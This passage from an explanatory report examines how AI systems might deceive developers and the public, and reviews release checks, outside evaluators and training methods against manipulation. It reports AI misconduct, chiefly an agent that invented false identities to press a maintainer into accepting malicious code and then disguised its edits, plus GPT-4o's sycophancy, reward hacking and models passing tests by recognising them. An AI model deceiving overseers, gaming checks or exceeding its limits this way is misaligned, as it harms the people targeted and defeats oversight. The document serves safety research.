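| Staff trials | Testers' impressions | The model adapts to the testers, or managers overrule their doubts |
| User trials | Ratings and usage | Users like the fault |
| Written report | A summary of the evidence | The writers make mistakes, or rely on the model's account of its own tests |
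| Outside review | The reviewers' judgement | The reviewers see only what the company gives them |

Several of these errors can happen without a deceptive system. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found one in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer when summarising a survey of staff who used the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway, partly because the sample was small.

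### Releases that nobody can take back

A company can release an ordinary product despite some doubt about it because it can withdraw the product later. Suppose a sound release does 1 unit of good, and a faulty one does 20 units of harm before the company withdraws it. The release is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is below about 5 per cent. If a fault does a million units of harm because nobody can undo it, the chance must be below one in a million.

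Tests rarely reduce doubt that far. Suppose engineers start out 80 per cent confident that a system is safe, then give it a test that every safe system passes and one unsafe system in twenty also passes. If the system passes, they should still see a 1.2 per cent chance that it is unsafe. That is low enough for the ordinary product, but more than ten thousand times too high for the irreversible one.

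Passing five such tests would be enough if the tests were independent. But if the one unsafe system in twenty passes because it recognises tests, it will probably also pass the other four, and the chance will stay at about 1.2 per cent. Critch and Krueger's scenario has both problems, because nobody could withdraw a prepotent system and a deceptive one would fool all the tests.

The irreversible step may also come before public release, when a company starts using a model internally, because the model can then affect people outside the company without anyone approving a launch. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, including an unreleased one it was testing internally.

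Developers and evaluators have begun to examine internal use for this reason. Anthropic says it conducts a review before internal deployment, and its risk report considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

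On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

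The user trial was a poor check on this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials included the same kind of ratings among their measures. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would do well on those ratings. OpenAI also believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem.

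By Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. On that description, the update was a small case of unrecognised misalignment. But it was far from narrow deception, because the model had learned to please users in general and nothing suggests that it modelled OpenAI's staff or tried to influence the launch. It also had no power to resist withdrawal.

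OpenAI promised to let deception, unreliability and personality problems block future launches, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. This policy would probably have stopped this update, because people had noticed problems that the scores didn't reflect. It would help less against a system with a good model of the testers, which could shape their impressions too. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and report problems directly, which should be more informative than a thumbs-up.

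### An agent that tried to persuade a software maintainer

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent deliberately targeted a person whose approval it needed. AISI was testing whether models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's maintainers, who look after its code, had to approve any change. The agent researched them, invented several people and used these false identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that any harm resulted.

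AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs, nine of them with Mythos 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

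The maintainer was in a similar position to the developers in the narrow deception scenario, because an AI system needed one person's approval before something harmful could be released. But the maintainer had not created the agent, and the agent was trying to complete a task, not to get itself released. It was also offering unfamiliar code to a stranger, which invites suspicion. An engineer would be much more trusting of a system they had relied on for months. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

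AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but by then the misbehaviour had gone on for up to three days. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other people affected. Its evaluators must now justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models. The first is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and the second is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents about its models, but knowing about them had not prevented the incidents.

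In October, Anthropic published a fuller investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a separate report by AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. An improvement that came from better training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the newer models behaved better only because they recognised the test, their good behaviour is little evidence of how they would act after release.

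### What the reviews of 2026 concluded

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

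Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

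Limited ability is a good reason to think that a model is safe, because it holds even if the model has deceived everyone about its intentions. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on developers measuring ability correctly. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, meaning the models score too high for the tests to measure further progress.

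METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Missing such a threshold would be a mild form of the mistake that Critch and Krueger call unrecognised prepotence. Tests that are too easy would be enough to cause it, even without any deception by the models.

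Google reached reassuring conclusions about its own model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Google also concludes in its safety report that AI has not significantly accelerated its research overall, and that people remain involved even where models have taken over parts of the work. The sabotage result is evidence against a system that takes every opportunity to mislead its overseers, but weaker evidence against one that can tell planted opportunities from real ones.

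Developers also look for bad intentions in the reasoning that models write out before acting, but this reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence.

### Evaluators who can look for themselves

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report. The company could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in an argument but are unlikely to discover evidence the company overlooked.

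Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement in October, under which a METR team receives access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Their access lets them rely less on Anthropic's own investigations, but they would still need to run tests and read original records themselves, because a system that had misled Anthropic's staff might mislead them with the same summaries.

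Anthropic can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

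SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might sway an evaluator when the evidence is ambiguous and a harsh reading would delay a friend's project, though it wouldn't stop the evaluator from noticing a failed test.

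Evaluators also depend on staff who will speak to them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, and recalled replying that talking to METR was the job. The three also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

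The public accounts don't show who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and giving an evaluator access does not entitle every employee to share everything. But if staff can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, they may not voice the doubts that evaluators most need to hear. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before a review begins, would protect both sides.

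### Several people with a veto

A company could also require several people to approve a release. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault, and any one of them can stop the launch. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the report they all read conceals the fault, the chance that all three miss it rises to nearly 11 per cent, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

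Giving the reviewers different evidence would help more than adding reviewers. One might run new tests while another reads the raw records of the model's behaviour. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers' evidence differed from the user trial's, but the testers apparently could not veto the release.

Vetoes also block some safe systems. If each of the three reviewers wrongly rejects one safe system in ten, and their errors are independent, together they will block 27 per cent of safe systems. That error rate is too high for routine updates but may be reasonable for a system that nobody could withdraw.

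### Releasing in stages, and waiting

*Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) describes a staged release, in which Google gave the model to people who protect computer systems before releasing it to others. Stages limit the damage from faults that show up early and that users dislike. OpenAI's small user trial was also a stage, but it made the company more confident in a faulty model. A system that could predict its developers' decisions might behave well until the final stage.

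Staged release is most useful if the developers can still withdraw the system. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o quickly because it still had the earlier version and controlled the computers that ran the new one. To be able to withdraw a much more capable system, a company would also have to prevent it from copying itself elsewhere or taking control of the means of shutting it down.

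Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The wait would cover internal use, which checks on public release can miss.

Reviewers can get better evidence after a model is released. In May 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with the company's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied solely on the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

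How much a 90-day wait would reveal depends on the fault. GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious in three days, but only after the model had reached a great many users. A company that kept a model idle for 90 days might learn nothing. Other faults take longer to find. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. If a system could keep up a deception throughout the wait, the value of waiting would depend on whether evaluators used the time to run tests that the system could not anticipate.

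### Cost, speed and who writes the rules

All these safeguards take time and skilled people. A company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't, and users go without a better product in the meantime. Delay can also reduce safety if the new model would help defenders repair software before attackers exploit it. These drawbacks are a reason to reserve the slowest checks for large increases in capability, as Amodei's waiting period would do. But someone must then judge whether an increase is large, and a model that hid its abilities could be released without the wait.

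According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to their own advantage. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and a large company can afford to produce such a document much more easily than a small one. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Leading companies might support common rules to keep out competitors, or because none wants to slow down alone, so their support doesn't show which motive is stronger.

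Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR works at Anthropic with the company's consent. Amodei's November plan would legally require leading developers to have outside testing and embedded evaluators. If the law also let a public body choose and pay the evaluators, companies would have less influence over them, and small developers would not bear the cost.

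## Safeguards for technology that models people

Reviews and waiting periods give people a better chance of catching a deceptive system before they release it. Other safeguards would act earlier, by limiting what a system learns about people, what it gains by influencing them, or who can use its models of people.

### Building systems that know little about people

The most radical proposal is to build advanced AI systems that don't model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into this approach.

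The main argument is that audits are less reliable when an AI system has learned what its auditors approve of. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and planners judge the design by whether it looks good to them. If the system has learned only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what planners approve of, it may have found a flawed design that appeals to them.

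Suppose half of the system's designs are sound and the planners approve all of those. If they also approve one in ten of the flawed designs, an approved design has a 91 per cent chance of being sound. If the system makes nine in ten of the flawed designs look good enough for the planners to approve, the chance falls to 53 per cent.

Avoiding human models would reduce the risk of releasing a deceptive system but not eliminate it. Even without such models, developers who keep fixing a system until planners stop complaining will tend to end up with a version whose remaining flaws the planners can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this effect weaker because it acts only when people review the system, not throughout training.

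They also argue that programming errors are more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about people. If an error reversed the goal of a system built to satisfy human preferences, the system would work to frustrate them. The same error in a puzzle-solving system would do less harm. They also worry that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small mistake could turn modelling into manipulation.

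Predicting behavior is different from causing it, so how easily a model of people can be used to manipulate them depends on whether anything uses its predictions to choose what they see. For example, a police department might use a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives will solve, and nobody would expect the model to start planning unsolvable crimes. But anyone who searched the model for the features of unsolved crimes would have useful advice for criminals. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly added a search to a model of players' choices and used it to steer them.

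Garrabrant later explained the closeness differently, in a discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Inspecting a system's internal workings might show whether it is reasoning about physics or about people. It would be much harder to tell whether reasoning about people is aimed at helping or manipulating them. Developers could therefore enforce a ban on all reasoning about people more easily than a ban on manipulation.

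Shah's main reply was that such a ban would also rule out a valuable safeguard, human feedback on how a system reasons as well as on its results, because the system learns about the people giving feedback in order to satisfy them. Shah also argued that the task usually matters more than the source of the feedback, since a system that designs transistors has much less use for psychology than one that sells things. A far more capable system that pursued its own goals might quickly learn about people anyway.

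Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that their proposal would be difficult to carry out. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They suggested training systems in computer-generated worlds, which contain less information about people than human text and video do. Developers of the leading systems have instead trained them on vast amounts of human writing and then on human ratings, so the original proposal can no longer be applied to those systems.

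Developers can still limit the modelling of people in narrower ways. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can do valuable work without modelling people. Developers can avoid training general systems for sales and marketing, an approach Shah also favoured. They can also withhold information about particular auditors, so that the system has to predict them from a general model of people. That would make narrow deception harder but do little against mass deception, which may need only a rough model of people in general.

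### Keeping precise human models private

Critch and Krueger suggested that an independent institution keep precise models of people private and use them to test AI systems in simulation. The institution could, for example, simulate an engineer who must decide whether to approve a piece of software, and have the AI system report to that engineer. The institution would know whether the software was safe and could check what the simulated engineer came to believe. To test for mass deception, it could simulate a varied public instead.

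The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers hold back some of their data to check whether a program has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. If the institution published its human models, developers could adjust a system until it behaved well with those simulated people. They might do this by accident if they fixed only the faults that appeared with the public models. Good behaviour in the test would be poor evidence of how the system treats anyone else. Critch and Krueger warn that this would increase the risks of unrecognised prepotence and unrecognised misalignment.

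A secret test can also lose its value through repeated use. Suppose an unsafe system has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 unsafe versions, and their results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The institution would have to limit the number of attempts or keep replacing its simulated people.

Another reason for secrecy is that a simulated person can be used to train an AI model to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly checks what a simulated listener believes and rewards the model based on those beliefs. Models trained this way did much better than models that were only instructed to persuade or were rewarded only for the final outcome. They also succeeded with simulated listeners they had not trained on, and learned to find out about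 the listener before trying to persuade them. These results come from simulation, so they aren't evidence that the models would be equally successful with people.

Hold-out tests would be only as good as the simulated people in them. Digital twins tend to reason better than the people they represent, so a system that fails to deceive the twins might still deceive the people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) offers a way to check for such differences. It measured people's beliefs repeatedly during conversations with AI persuaders, then compared the changes with those of a simulated person. Most studies measure beliefs only before and after a conversation, so they can't show which part of it changed someone's mind.

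Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders could not check whether the institution's models were accurate, and anyone who stole them could use them to manipulate people very effectively. A system might also detect that it was talking to a simulation and behave better than it would with a real engineer.

### Correcting feedback for what graders believed

Models of people can also help developers interpret feedback from people who misunderstood what they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Forré, describes an earlier experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Graders watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known what the graders believed, they could have interpreted that approval as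 support for grasping the ball.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They assume that a grader's score is

the sum over all features of (how far the grader believes the feature is present × its value to the grader).

The true worth of the behaviour is the same sum, calculated from how far each feature is actually present instead of how far the grader believes it is. A developer who knows what graders believed can therefore work out the value of each feature from their scores, then apply those values to what really happened.

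Suppose the only features are grasping the ball and moving smoothly. A grader gives 5 points to a video in which they believe the hand did both, and 4 points to one in which they believe it grasped the ball but moved jerkily. The first score alone doesn't show how much each feature is worth, but the two together show that grasping is worth 4 points and smoothness 1. If the hand in the first video actually moved smoothly but never touched the ball, its behaviour was worth 1 point, although the grader gave it 5.

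The method works only if graders' beliefs vary enough to separate the values. Graders don't have to notice every instance of a harmful feature, but they must sometimes believe that it is present. If no grader ever recognised a kind of sabotage, their scores wouldn't show how bad they considered it. The developer can sometimes fill a gap with assumptions about what graders value. In one of the paper's examples, graders see a hand and a button from below and can't tell the upper positions from the lower ones. Their feedback still reveals their values if the developer can assume that they don't care which way round the scene is.

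In practice, developers don't know exactly what graders believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model to represent what happened, and an adapted version of it to represent what a grader would believe. Developers might tell the adapted version to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that may miss the same things people do. Lang and Forré have not tested this, and they caution that a model may imitate people's answers without internally representing those people's beliefs.

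This safeguard would mainly address narrow deception that a system learns from its graders' mistakes. To keep the belief model from helping a deceiver, developers could store it separately and give the system only the corrected scores, although a capable system might still learn something about the graders from those scores.

### Removing the reward for influencing people

Developers could also change what a system's training rewards, without limiting what the system knows about people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method for protecting "delicate" things, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what the right outcome would be. The method scores each action as if the delicate thing had developed without the system's influence, so the system gets no reward from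 changing it.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If training scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short route, because it still responds to changes it didn't set out to cause.

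The researchers also simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The new objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little effect on the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But preferences still shifted, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat. Removing the reward for influence doesn't prevent influence as a side effect. If the articles that most interest someone also radicalise them, a recommender that isn't rewarded for changing their views may still do so.

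In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also address the side effects, using a human model. They train the model on users' past choices, then predict how those users' preferences would change under a new recommender before its release, and how they would change if users saw random items instead. The penalty is the difference between how much users would value the recommended items in the two cases. If a user would value a video at 0.9 after months with the recommender but at 0.2 after months of random items, the video adds 0.7 to the penalty.

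In the researchers' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards the same preferences. By their measure, it did 35 per cent worse than a recommender that considered only users' immediate choices. That recommender did 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty. The users were simulated, so the accuracy of such predictions for real people is untested. The method also penalises harmless changes, such as a growing interest in good films that a user would never have found at random.

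Neither study applied its method to beliefs about an AI system's safety, and doing so would cause problems. A system with no reason to change its developers' beliefs would have no reason to deceive them or to tell them about a fault. A penalty on changing beliefs would discourage it from correcting their mistakes. Developers want their beliefs to change when the evidence warrants it, but they could reward that directly only if they already knew whether the system was safe.

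### Stopping plans that pay off later

Some deception takes several steps. In the laboratory games described earlier, deceivers told the truth until an important round and then lied. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that would not reward such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come later, so a system can learn to prepare a deception long before it pays off. MONA rewards each action with

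immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A first step that makes it easier to mislead people later therefore gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the step itself is good.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which almost any program would pass, so its measured reward rose even though its programs were poor. Training with MONA produced much better programs, despite a lower measured reward. In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to grant the loan. Ordinary training taught it to hide clues to the nationality in the rewritten text, but MONA did not.

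MONA doesn't prevent deception that takes only one step, such as flattery or a single misleading report, because the system can still gain by making the overseer overestimate an action. The system might also follow a long deceptive plan for reasons unrelated to the rewards in this training. And since the overseer must see the point of each step, the system won't learn excellent strategies that people don't understand. Because of this limitation, the researchers don't recommend the method for present systems, whose potential for harm they considered limited in early 2025. The method is most relevant to narrow deception by a very capable system that builds up trust over time.

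One-step deception needs other methods, such as direct penalties. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a penalty on sycophancy, tested by having users say they liked or disliked the same piece of content. The penalty narrowed the gap between the models' ratings in the two cases, with no consistent loss on a test of general knowledge, but the ratings still depended somewhat on the user's opinion.

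A developer can only write a penalty for a fault they know about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically reads the system's responses during training, identifies new bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for them. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually worsened results on outside tests. With the evolving penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results. The method should help with habits that spread to most responses, because these are easy to spot, but it would help less with a rare deception aimed at one person, or with a falsehood that the language model also judged to be true.

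### Limiting personal data, speed and length

Privacy rules limit the information anyone can use to build a model of a person. People in the EU can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Since October 2025, EU rules have allowed political advertisers to use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to that use. These rules also ban profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

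These rules protect privacy, but they probably do little to prevent mass deception, because personal information added little to political persuasion in the largest trials. Data limits could matter more inside an AI company, where a system may have access to the messages of the people who will decide on its release. The company could keep those messages, and records of earlier release decisions, out of the system's training data and memory. These limits would have to be strict, because in Park and colleagues' study about 1,300 words from a person were enough to predict many of their survey answers.

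Companies can also switch off an assistant's memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks from long-term memory in commercial assistants, left out Meta AI and Perplexity because both stopped offering the feature during the study. Without memory, users have to repeat themselves, and the assistant may give advice that ignores what they said in earlier conversations.

Companies could also limit the speed and length of an assistant's replies, since such limits removed the AI's lead over expert debaters. Limiting all replies would make assistants much less useful for other tasks, and limiting only political conversations would require someone to decide what counts as political.

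Developers could apply the same idea to safety reports. Suppose a system writes a report with 400 claims, of which five are false, and its developers have time to check 40. If they choose the 40 at random, they have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. Limiting the report to 40 claims would let them check every one. The system could still leave out the most important fact, so developers would also need evidence from other sources.

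### Laws and company thresholds

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

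The Act's ban on manipulative techniques covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so it could apply even when nobody intended to distort people's behaviour, although companies may dispute what "purposefully" means. The ban is better suited to commercial products that mislead customers than to narrow deception. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. A system that deceived its developers in internal tests would therefore mostly fall outside the ban until its release, when the deception would already have succeeded.

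The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to Critch and Krueger's concern. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four specified risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. This risk covers the manipulation of large populations and of high-stakes decision-makers, who could include the people who approve a release. Signing is voluntary, and the available tests limit how good an assessment can be.

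AI companies have also set their own rules, but they disagree about whether persuasion needs a capability threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks for which its safety framework sets thresholds. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

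OpenAI's approach fits the evidence that influence campaigns fail mostly for lack of an audience, because investigators can remove campaigns that start to spread. But usage restrictions apply to customers and don't stop a model from misleading the company's own staff. A threshold requires a company to measure the ability before release, regardless of who might use it. Google's threshold would be more useful against narrow deception if the company also tested how well a model could persuade its own engineers.

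### Which safeguards address which scenario

| Safeguard | Against mass deception | Against narrow deception | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding human models | Strong for specialised systems, too late for leading ones | The same, though hiding information about auditors may still help | Argument only | Less useful systems and less human oversight |
| Private human models for hold-out tests | Possible, with a simulated public | Possible, with simulated reviewers | Argument, plus early work on simulated listeners | Outsiders can't check the tests, and thieves could misuse the models |
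| Correcting feedback for graders' beliefs | Little | Useful if graders sometimes notice the fault | Proofs and small worked examples | Requires a model of what graders miss |
| Removing or penalising influence on preferences | Useful for recommenders | Hard to apply | Simulated users | May discourage helpful influence |
| MONA | Little against one-step persuasion | Useful against plans with several steps | Tests on language models and a simple simulated world | Loses good strategies that overseers don't understand |
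| Penalties for flattery and similar habits | Some | Some, for faults that someone notices | Training experiments | Constant searching for new faults |
| Limits on personal data | Small | Larger, if they cover staff messages | Persuasion trials, mostly indirect | Less helpful assistants |
| Limits on speed and length | Reduces the AI's advantage | Useful for safety reports | One experiment on political persuasion | Slower and less complete answers |
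| Laws and company thresholds | Some, against known companies | Weak before release | Little evidence yet on their effects | Paperwork and disputes over definitions |

Several of these safeguards would work better together. MONA doesn't prevent one-step deception, so other methods would have to. Hold-out tests could show whether penalties had removed a habit or only taught the system to hide it from the judge that applied them. Other safeguards conflict, since a developer can't fully avoid human models and also use them to correct graders' mistakes.

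### Measuring the net effect

Critch and Krueger's condition was that technology for modelling people should reduce existential risk overall. Nobody can measure that risk directly, but researchers could measure how human models change important decisions, such as whether to release an AI system. They could give reviewers a set of AI systems with known faults, including some trained to conceal them. Only half of the reviewers would use tools based on human models, and the deceptive systems they reviewed would have access to the same models.

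Suppose 100 of the systems are unsafe, and five of those are deceptive. Without human models, reviewers approve 20 per cent of both kinds, or 20 systems. With human models, reviewers understand the evidence better and approve only 10 per cent of the 95 that aren't deceptive. But the deceptive systems also understand the reviewers better, so reviewers approve 60 per cent of them.

| | Without human models | With human models |
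|---|---|---|
| Faulty but not deceptive systems approved | 19 | 9.5 |
| Deceptive systems approved | 1 | 3 |
| Total approved | 20 | 12.5 |
| Total harm, if a deceptive system does ten times as much | 29 | 39.5 |

In this example, human models reduce the number of bad releases by more than a third but increase the total harm, so a study that only counted mistakes would give the wrong answer. Researchers would also need to estimate how common deceptive systems are and how much damage each kind of release could do, which is much harder than measuring approval rates.

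For the general public, researchers should measure how well people distinguish true claims from false ones. If an assistant raises average belief in true claims from 60 to 75 per cent and in false claims from 40 to 45 per cent, the gap widens from 20 points to 30, and its users are better informed. Researchers would then have to measure the gap again when someone uses the same human model to try to mislead people. The experiments in which human models helped groups to cooperate show that benefits are possible, but they did not measure what a hostile user could do with the same models.

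Checking for manipulative language cannot replace measuring changes in people's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making people depend on it or encouraging risky investments. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. A company could therefore remove everything its detector flagged without making its model any less influential.

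Language models that predicted the change in belief directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated the changes and others underestimated them. These predictions are too inaccurate to replace tests on people. Their accuracy also indicates how much such a model could help a deceiver, so researchers should track it over time. If it improves faster than reviewers' ability to catch planted deceptions, deceivers are gaining an advantage over reviewers.

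These measurements would apply only to systems about as capable as those tested. A reviewer who catches every planted deception by a current model might miss one by its successor, so researchers would have to repeat the trials, with new faults and new reviewers, for each large increase in capability.
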